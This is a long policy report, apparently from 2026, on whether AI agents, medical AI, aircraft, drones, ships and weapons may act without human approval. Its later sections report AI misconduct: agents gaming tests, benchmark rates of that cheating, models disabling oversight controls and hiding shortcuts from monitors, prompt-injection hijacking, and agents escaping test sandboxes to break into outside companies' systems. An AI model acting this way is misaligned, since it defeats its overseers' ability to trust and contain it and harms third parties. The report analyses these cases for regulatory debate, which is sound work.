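Every prescription that Nolla's AI issues will carry the identifying number of an overseeing prescriber. In the final phase, that prescriber may have seen only one case in ten. The licensed prescriber then contributes a name but hardly any judgement. This is close to what Elish called a moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

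### Who can license a machine to prescribe?

Utah's agreements suspend only the state's enforcement of its own rules. Federal law still requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", and the FDA has authority over medical devices. As with cars, the federal government regulates the product and the states regulate the person. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states control. Some experts think it is also a device that needs the FDA's authorisation. The FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot and, Perrone reports, plans a hands-off approach for now.

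A bill in Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), would settle part of this by counting an AI as a practitioner if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the AI. This would not obviously help Doctronic, which has a waiver rather than a statute authorising it to prescribe and has no known FDA clearance. The bill went to a House committee in January 2025 and will expire with this Congress.

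Some state legislators want a permanent licence instead of a waiver. Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* would create a "board of autonomous medical practice" to license AI providers. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that the bill would allow a fully autonomous AI to diagnose, treat or prescribe without human supervision. The bill follows a model from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. The bill's supporters say such systems could serve areas with too few doctors. An Iowa physicians' group replied that a person with medical training should act as a safety check, especially while the models are new.

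Other states are moving the opposite way. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) found that legislatures and regulators had limited autonomous clinical decisions and restricted AI in therapy. Texas allows AI to recommend a diagnosis, but the American Medical Association notes that a practitioner must be using it within the scope of their own licence. The federal health department, meanwhile, is funding AI agents that diagnose and prescribe, and *US health officials move quickly to deploy medical AI despite concerns* (Jewett) reports that some officials are uneasy about the thin evidence.

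Licensing an AI as a clinician would let an authority examine it before it saw patients and withdraw the licence afterwards. But passing a medical licensing exam is much weaker evidence that an AI can do a clinical task than a trial on the task itself, like the one for eye disease. The exam samples a candidate's knowledge, and examiners assume that a person who passes will also have ordinary sense, whereas software can pass and still fail in ways no graduate would.

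### The second pilot

American rules require at least two pilots on a scheduled airliner, and European rules require two on commercial jets. Aircraft makers have proposed relaxing these rules, first by letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other stays at the controls, and then by letting a single pilot fly the whole trip.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas and published its conclusions in 2025. The researchers could not show that, with present cockpits, even the first step would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall ill or doze off unnoticed, would have nobody to catch a wrong setting, and would have to leave the controls to use the toilet. A colleague woken in an emergency would need time to become fully alert. EASA turned its attention to technology that could make two-pilot flights safer.

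These reasons concern what the second person does for the first, which involves very little steering. An autopilot can hold a course all night, but to replace the second person it would also have to detect that the pilot was confused and decide when to stop following the pilot's commands. Designers have solved part of this problem in small aircraft. Since 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified an emergency system from Garmin that chooses an airport and lands the aircraft if the pilot cannot.

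US law already lets a charter aircraft with no more than nine passenger seats fly on instruments with an autopilot in place of a second pilot, if the autopilot is approved and working and the pilot has enough experience on that aircraft model. Regulators accept more risk when fewer people are on board, and the exception shows that the two-pilot rule does not rest on a principle that only people may do the job.

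Fatal airline accidents are so rare that evidence about new arrangements is also hard to collect. If flights with two pilots have one fatal accident in every 5 million, a new arrangement would need about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. Simulators can show how a tired pilot handles a failure, but they are poor at showing how often the failure will happen when nobody else is awake.

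### Drones beyond the operator's sight

The FAA has been more willing to change the human role for drones, which carry nobody on board, than for crewed aircraft. Under its basic rule for small commercial drones, a certified remote pilot must be able to see the aircraft and may fly only one at a time. Delivery companies such as Zipline and Wing obtained individual approvals to fly beyond the pilot's sight.

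In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules, known as Part 108, for flying drones beyond the operator's sight. They would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet. The company would hold a permit or certificate, an operations supervisor would be responsible for its flights, and flight coordinators would monitor them. None of these people would need a pilot's certificate, because the drone would mostly fly itself.

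The proposal moves responsibility from a licensed individual to a licensed organisation. This makes sense where the company chooses the software, the routes and the number of drones each coordinator watches. It does less to protect people on the ground and in low-flying aircraft, who depend on the drone's ability to detect and avoid them. Requiring the pilot to see the drone gives them some protection, though crude, and any rule that replaces it has to protect them at least as well.

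### The master of an empty ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has used four degrees of autonomy. At degree one, seafarers on board run a ship with some automated processes. At degree two, people elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers remain on board. At degree three, people elsewhere control the ship with nobody on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes the decisions by itself. The IMO recognises that a ship may operate at several degrees during a single voyage, perhaps with a crew in harbour and without one at sea.

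Maritime law assumes throughout that ships have crews. The Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a qualified master and officers to be in charge of each ship. The collision regulations require a lookout "by sight and hearing", and a master who learns of people in distress at sea must normally go to help them. A rewritten lookout rule might count a camera as sight, but pulling survivors out of the water would be very hard without a crew aboard.

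The IMO has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships to deal with such gaps. Under the timetable its safety committee set in 2025, a voluntary version was due in May 2026. A mandatory code would follow by July 2030 and take effect on 1 January 2032. The interval is meant to let countries learn from ships that use the voluntary version.

The IMO's working groups agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master may work ashore if the technology allows it, but must be able to intervene. Even a degree four ship would therefore probably not be fully autonomous.

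Ships need a person available for practical reasons. A car in trouble can stop on the shoulder within seconds, but a ship that loses power in a storm keeps drifting, and help may be days away. Crews also fight fires and repair engines. Short coastal routes are easier, and Norway built the electric container ship Yara Birkeland to sail one without a crew, but it entered service in 2022 with people on board.

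### What is missing in each field

| Task | What is mainly missing | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Use by clinics, more than permission | Payment and a route to a specialist |
| Reading mammograms alone | Evidence | A trial with no radiologist for low-risk scans |
| Renewing prescriptions | Evidence of outcomes and a clear federal basis | Independent follow-up of patients and a decision by the FDA |
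| Flying an airliner with one pilot | Technical ability and evidence | A cockpit that copes when the pilot cannot |
| Flying drones out of sight | A responsible holder to replace the pilot | A certified company and reliable collision avoidance |
| Crossing an ocean without a crew | Technical ability and settled rules | Repair, firefighting and rescue without people on board |

Public acceptance matters in all of these fields, but it is hard to separate from professional interest. Cicero's director of health policy told Perrone that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from doctors' economic fears. Pilots' unions also have jobs to protect, but EASA, which does not, came to much the same conclusion about flying with one pilot. The Utah board asked for a suspension and offered to help design a safer programme, which is more than a profession would do if it only wanted to keep competitors out.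 A regulator can test whether an objection is about safety by asking what trial would satisfy the opponent, because someone who would reject any result has another motive.

A qualified person is easiest to replace where a wrong answer leads to another check. If IDx-DR refers a patient unnecessarily, a specialist can correct the mistake before treatment begins. A patient whose disease it misses has less protection, but the advice to return in a year limits the delay. An airliner over the Atlantic has no such second check, so the machine would have to handle every emergency that a pilot would have handled.

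## Should AI agents be allowed to act without human approval?

In most places, no law requires anyone to examine an AI agent before it is used or to watch it work. A company can usually start using one immediately to answer customers, write software or order supplies, whereas an airline would need an authority's agreement to fly with an empty cockpit. The law has mostly not kept up with agents, although it delays driverless cars. There are exceptions for some tasks. In the EU, the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, including an agent's decisions on loan applications, and in Illinois an agent that acts as a therapist breaks state law.

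Agents are also improving much faster than legislatures usually act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts the two in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that in four years AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Agents are also improving quickly at other work, but are less capable at it. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that the best agents now do passable work on about a fifth of a set of freelance jobs, up from 2.5% a year earlier. A company may still let an agent work unsupervised even if it fails four in five of these jobs.

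### Contracts that nobody reads

Contract law has let software act alone for about a quarter of a century. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every American state except New York has adopted, provides that two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. A 2000 federal statute adds that the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind. A 2005 UN convention has a similar rule for international trade.

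If a shop's AI purchasing agent orders 500 chairs overnight from a supplier's AI sales agent, the shop can't cancel the order merely because nobody approved it. The purchasing agent itself owes nothing because it is not a legal person.

The 1999 statute was written mainly for programs that follow fixed rules. Its official comment acknowledged that AI might one day act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt. A Singapore case shows how hard that could be. In 2017, after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold currency at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that the buyers had made a mistake and that the seller had to be treated as knowing it. Because a program can't know anything, the Court of Appeal looked mainly at what the seller's programmer had known when he wrote the program, which included a fallback price, and in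 2020 it ruled for the seller. That approach works when a programmer chose the rule that produced the price. If an AI agent arrives at an absurd price by itself, what the programmer knew reveals very little about whether the seller should be treated as knowing of the mistake.

Contract law also protects only the people who make a contract. If an agent breaks into a business's computers, that business has no contract with the agent's owner. In its policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), the think tank Interface expects the existing law on negligence and defective products to apply to agents, but courts have yet to settle how.

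### What current rules miss

Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations. The law mostly treats agents as ordinary "AI systems", which they argue causes problems under the EU's AI Act. The Act assigns duties according to a system's intended purpose. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so its developer can state the goal but not list the actions in advance.

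The Act also separates the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. Suppose a company downloads a free model, runs it in a loop and lets it change a customer database. Most of the danger comes from what the company added, and Osmond and Jego say that the Act has no clear way to divide responsibility for the combined system. They overstate this somewhat, because the Act treats a company as the provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. But the Act's list of high-risk uses does not cover many agents that could do damage, including one that tidies a customer database.

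They find a similar problem in NIST's risk framework, which relies heavily on testing. A tester can check a single answer against the correct one, but an agent may reach the same goal by a different route each time.

Osmond and Jego want regulators to examine what engineers control: the agent's instructions, its tools, the data it can reach, and its sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate software. The British data protection regulator has warned that an agent might have access to more personal data than it needs. Osmond and Jego reply that this happens because a developer failed to restrict the access. Their approach has a practical advantage, since an inspector can read a list of permissions but can't inspect an agent's "judgement".

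They trust those controls too much, though. They say an agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded" by its instructions, its permissions and the software around it. But an agent with permission to run code can use it to look for a way round its other limits, and some agents found one in 2026.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. They examined how giving agents more control affects 14 values. They found that greater autonomy increases both the benefits and the risks for efficiency, but mainly adds risk for privacy, safety and security.

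Mitchell and colleagues make their clearest argument about security. Developers who decide which functions an agent has can block a dangerous one, for example by preventing contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create a function that the developers never considered and so never blocked. A related safety problem is that actions that look harmless one at a time can be harmful in combination. Mitchell and colleagues therefore prefer partly autonomous agents, with firm limits on their actions and a reliable way for people to override them.

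The evidence came from product announcements, industry surveys, case studies and earlier research. It supports a plausible argument that risk rises as people give up control, but does not measure by how much.

Mitchell and colleagues' claim to have found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy needs more qualification now than when they made it. In April 2025, according to Interface, even the most advanced agents available needed regular check-ins and sign-off from users. Today a coding agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again for hours, and popular tools let the user switch off requests for approval. This has an obvious benefit, since the user no longer has to approve each attempt. These agents create and execute new code, which puts them at the highest level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. But an agent working in a sandbox that it cannot leave and that contains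 nothing valuable is still within constraints set in advance, so their objection does not apply. The important legal question is therefore whether those constraints hold.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The case is a good argument for human judgement, but those people had independent information to check. Someone approving an agent's two-hundredth command of the day often has only the agent's own description of what the command does.

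*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion but defines a fully autonomous AI differently, as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. An agent that works all night on a goal its user chose would not meet this definition, so the paper's position is easier to defend than Mitchell and colleagues' but rules out much less.

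The most persuasive of their 12 arguments concern deception. They cite experiments in which advanced models tried to disable oversight controls after researchers strongly pushed them to pursue a goal. Other experiments found that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. If both happen in ordinary use, a supervisor who relies on the agent's explanation may approve something harmful.

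Some of the other arguments for requiring human approval are much weaker. One relies on a count of AI incidents reported in the media, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then passed 600 after ChatGPT launched. The number of people using AI also rose enormously in that period, so the count cannot show that each use became more dangerous. Another argument is that human oversight would preserve jobs, but keeping people in jobs that only slow machines down is a poor way to support them.

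Adewumi and colleagues also answer six counterarguments. To the claim that human involvement holds back progress, they reply that removing people would make them redundant and deprive them of a sense of value. This reply doesn't address cases where waiting for a person causes harm, such as a cyberattack that unfolds in seconds. Their reply to the claim that companies' safety methods are enough is stronger. Those methods have reduced harmful outputs, by 95% in one case the paper cites, but models have still misbehaved in tests after these methods were applied.

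Adewumi and colleagues refuse to put a time limit on their position because some of their arguments would hold however good AI became. The argument from deception is an exception because it depends on how models behave, which researchers can measure. They also leave developers and others to decide what responsible oversight means in each field. This is a large gap, because people are bad at supervising machines that rarely fail.

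### Limiting autonomy without limiting capability

Feng and colleagues argue that the developer decides when an agent must stop and ask for approval, so there is an option between banning autonomous agents and placing no limits on them. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a much weaker one runs alone on a simple task.

The developer can also restrict an agent's tools without making the agent itself less capable. A bank might let an agent read account records all night but give it no way to move money. Or the bank might let the agent prepare payments but require an employee to release each one.

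Approving an agent's actions takes time, and people stop paying attention before they run out of time. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day and a person needs 20 seconds to check each. Checking them all takes 100 minutes, and by the end the person is probably approving actions without reading them. If only six of the actions spend money, delete data or contact an outsider, checking those takes two minutes. A law that required approval for every action would therefore lead people to approve most of them unread. It would be better to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo or that affect people who never agreed to deal with the agent.

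This approval rule would not catch steps that look harmless but do damage in combination, so the agent would still need a secure sandbox and someone to check the finished work. An instruction to ask first also works only if the agent follows it, so software outside the agent's control has to enforce the limit.

### How often do agents cheat?

Researchers have begun to measure that reliability by giving agents tasks that can be passed with a shortcut. An agent that has to make a program pass a test might alter the test instead of fixing the program. This is called reward hacking because developers train models by rewarding success, and a model can learn to get the reward without doing the work.

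Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, published its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the cheating rate across 25 scenarios ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. IT Brew published results from CheatBench, a similar test by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. An academic paper, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models, some of them older, on multi-step tasks that required tools.

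| Test | Lowest cheating rate | Highest cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's tracker | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| CheatBench | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (a DeepSeek model) |

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases on Gray Swan's tracker and 11% on CheatBench. A regulator that set a maximum cheating rate would also have to choose the tasks, and a developer who knew the tasks could train a model not to cheat on them. Still, Grok did badly and Opus 5.5 fairly well on both recent tests, so the differences between models are probably real.

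Even the lowest rate on the tracker is less comforting than it looks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet chances to cheat many times a day, so the target should be very close to zero. If an agent cheats with probability r at each opportunity, and the opportunities are independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in n opportunities is:

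1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

An agent that cheats at 0.8% of opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is about 98%. Keeping the chance below 1% would require a rate of about 0.01%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real opportunities are not independent and many are less likely to prompt cheating than the ones in a test. Most cheating also does little harm, such as a faked test result that wastes a programmer's afternoon, but the same behavior in an agent that checks train brakes could kill people.

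Developers can sometimes reduce cheating with a plain instruction such as "Do your own work," Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew. But he warned that training can teach models to hide their shortcuts from the software that monitors them. If that happens, the measured cheating rate may fall partly because cheating has become harder to detect.

Outsiders can also turn an agent against its user. In a prompt injection attack, they hide instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. This is the hijacking that Mitchell and colleagues feared. iAfrica reports that, within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Google's best models 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, and against one of Nvidia's open models 94.3% of the time. Google thus had the safest models on this measure and the worst on cheating, so a regulator could not rely on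 a single score to decide which agents can safely work alone.

### Agents that left the test environment

The most serious misconduct so far happened while developers were testing their own agents. In July 2026, two OpenAI agents broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. TechRadar treats the Hugging Face case as reward hacking on a larger scale, in which agents exploited flaws in a test instead of completing it as instructed. (Mitchell and colleagues worked at Hugging Face when they wrote their paper.)

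A handful of incidents cannot show how often agents escape, since nobody outside the companies knows how many tests ended without an escape. An agent is also more likely to escape during a test of its hacking ability than while working on a spreadsheet. But the incidents do contradict Osmond and Jego's claim that an agent stays within the limits its developers built. These developers knew their models better than any customer would, and their limits still failed. The harm also reached organisations that had not agreed to take part in the tests.

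A person approving each command might have prevented the break-ins, but only if they recognised the dangerous one among many. Cutting the test environment off from the internet would have been more reliable. For agents that can write code, lawmakers should therefore require strong containment before they consider how often users must approve commands.

### Amodei's plan and its critics

Most of the proposals that followed concern the companies that develop the strongest models. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law with five parts, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes:

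- Companies would assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally.
- Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- It would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing its models further.

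The waiting period is the part of the plan most relevant to human approval. AI agents already do much of the work of building new AI. If they did all of it, each generation could produce the next before anyone understood what had changed, so Amodei wants to limit the pace of development to keep people involved. The plan would not require a business to approve what its own agents do. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

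Many critics think the plan is too weak. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months. Research would continue in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would add 37 days if everyone adopted it. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so on these figures the waiting period would provide only a small part of the time he wants. The figures depend on the forecasting model and leave out any delay from the plan's other four parts.

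Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause research now and try to negotiate an international agreement. Two of his colleagues warn in Common Dreams that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so official approval might give companies an unearned reputation for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts with little argument that careful development will turn out well.

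The plan also has critics who oppose regulation. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), written about the September version, argues that large companies can afford to comply with such rules and new competitors cannot. It also recalls that OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears that now look exaggerated. That is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but GPT-2 only produced text, so a false alarm about it is a poor guide to the risk from agents that have already broken into other companies' systems. President Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown and called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that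 the November plan was also received coolly outside Anthropic.

Others doubt that Anthropic should have much say. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company was winning the race it proposed to slow down, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. The November plan partly answers this objection by asking for laws, but Anthropic's lobbying has not matched that request. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that the company has supported only one federal bill, its own draft. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block only models that threatened imminent catastrophe.

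Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that the draft did not include everything the company wants, that it should override state law only narrowly, and that the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block dangerous models. Mowshowitz was not satisfied. Bullock suggests a sensible test in which someone writes the strong bill that Amodei describes and sees whether Anthropic supports it.

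### Other proposals in America, Britain and the EU

Several members of Congress have also proposed controls on AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way to shut it down. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write guidelines for finding agents, identifying who built them and monitoring what they do. The Frontier Act would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". As WLRN described them in September, none of these three proposals would require a person to approve an agent's actions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest, permanently banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until federal rules exist.

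AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though Trump may resist whatever they pass.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The effect on businesses would depend on what control means. Most could accept a requirement that someone can always shut an agent down, but requiring someone to approve each consequential action would change how companies already use agents. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI law, so his call has no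 legal force for now.

The EU may soon apply an existing law to the incidents. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly in December, after both disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

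Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. The companies can say that they never intended to test anything outside the laboratory. The Commission can answer that the systems the agents entered were real and belonged to other people. If the companies are right, the Act covers an agent after its release but not a stronger one that escapes during development, and victims of the escaped agent would have to rely on ordinary hacking and negligence law.

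## Are there tasks that no machine should perform alone, however capable?

Most objections to letting machines work alone would disappear if the machines were good enough. Few people would insist on a safety driver in a car that never crashed. But some would still object to a weapon that chose its own targets and never hit the wrong one, or to a flawless program that decided who went to prison.

Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, sorts the objections to machine autonomy into three concerns. The first is practicality, or how to manage the risks of a new technology, with the driverless car as his example. The second is morality, or whether a machine should do certain things at all, with the autonomous weapon as his example. The third is legitimacy, which arises when public authorities hand their powers to software, such as the power to decide who receives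 a benefit.

Better performance addresses only the practical concern. Someone who thinks that no machine should decide to kill a person objects to its correct decisions as much as to its mistakes. Accuracy also doesn't give a machine legal authority, as a 2018 English tax case shows. The law allowed "an officer of the Board" to issue a notice to file a tax return, and a taxpayer fined for filing late pointed out that a computer had generated his, with no name or signature. The judge considered who had made the decision rather than whether it was right, and held that the law required a real "flesh and blood" officer.

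One task can raise all three concerns, and people often state a practical worry in moral language. A useful test is whether an objection would still hold if the machine made no mistakes.

### The moral case against autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A drone that a pilot steers and fires from a distant base is therefore not autonomous. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Warships have carried autonomous weapons since the 1970s, in the form of guns that automatically detect and destroy incoming missiles, and few people mind them. Activists say that drones able to choose their own targets have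 already been used in war, though not widely, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

The argument from dignity is that killing is so grave that a person should have to face the decision. A drone pilot is absent from the battlefield but still looks at a target and chooses to fire. With an autonomous weapon, nobody has to consider the particular person who dies. On this view, letting a machine's calculation decide the fate of a person who fears death would deny that people are equal in dignity. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called the prospect of machines with the power to take human life "morally repugnant" in 2018.

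The argument from accountability is that somebody must answer for a killing, and a machine cannot stand trial. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) lists the erosion of accountability among the main dangers. But the law can name a responsible person, and two Chinese scholars of military law have proposed that a commander or official who uses a fully autonomous weapon be criminally responsible for serious violations that follow.

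Chesterman finds a precedent in the law on mercenaries. A 1989 treaty tried to ban them, but it defined a mercenary partly by the desire for private gain, which is hard to prove, and few states signed. The 2008 Montreux Document instead stressed that states keep their legal obligations when they hire others to fight, and that they may not hand over some activities at all. Governments could apply the same principle to machines.

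Even a commander who is named as responsible may not be at fault, though. If nobody could have predicted what the weapon would attack, punishing the commander makes them what Elish called a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system they had little control over, while acquitting them leaves nobody to punish. This problem comes from the weapon's unpredictability, which engineers can test and reduce. Much of the accountability argument is therefore practical, and a more predictable weapon would weaken it without affecting the dignity argument.

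### Could precise machines spare civilians?

The laws of war require fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Defenders of autonomous weapons say machines might comply with these laws better than soldiers do. Many war crimes result from fatigue, fear or anger, which machines don't experience.

Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that software cannot judge people's intentions or recognise that a wounded enemy is surrendering. Chesterman regards these as technical problems that engineers can probably overcome, like those of driving a car among pedestrians. He may be right, but enemies, unlike most pedestrians, would study the machine and try to fool it, whether by disguising themselves or by making it fire at the wrong people.

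There is also no record, like the one for Waymo's cars, to check the prediction against. Public information often does not even show how much a person was involved in a particular attack.

Total civilian deaths could rise even if each attack killed fewer civilians. Suppose a new weapon kills half as many civilians per attack, but a government that no longer risks its own soldiers launches three times as many attacks. Civilian deaths then rise by half. A machine that feels no anger would also feel no reluctance, so it would fire on a crowd if ordered to unless someone had designed it to refuse.

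### What US policy requires

US policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, though many people believe it does. The policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the US Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

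The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

The directive controls these weapons mainly through testing and approval. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Tests must give enough confidence that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it keeps its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for input. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings can require a new review, which is a sensible rule for any machine whose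 software changes.

Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles do not need the senior review if an operator supervises them. This is reasonable, because missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, and shooting one down does not violate anyone's dignity.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for repeating the 2012 wording on human judgment without clarifying it. "Appropriate" could describe the judgment of a commander who watches every engagement or of one who releases a swarm and stops monitoring it. The department can also change the directive easily, since it is the department's own policy. Congress requires only that the department report any change within 30 days and explain it.

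American policy seems to be moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 without public disclosure. The doctrine suggests that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the report, adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons.

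### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier's refusal to allow such weapons led to a court case in 2026. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the defence department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic in late 2025 to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The directive permits autonomous weapons, so this wording would cover them. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

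The two refusals had different grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, which is a moral objection. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI is not reliable enough and proper safeguards do not exist. That objection is mostly practical, and Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability. The company had therefore not argued that machines should never decide to kill, although news reports presented the dispute as one about killer robots.

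Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called the concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had not raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk.

In August the California court held one of the two designations unlawful, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

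Both rulings can stand because they apply different statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute applied in California requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The one applied in Washington covers "any person" who manipulates a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October. Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

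Neither court had to decide whether AI may run an autonomous weapon, and as of April the department was not publicly known to have put Claude or any similar model in one. But the dispute shows how little a supplier's conditions can achieve. Anthropic's restriction was only a contract term. The company could not enforce it technically or see how the military used Claude, and the department could turn to a competitor. The government also had a fair point, which Anthropic did not deny, that elected officials should decide how the armed forces fight, so if the limit is worth having, Congress should write it into law.

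### Where the UN talks stand

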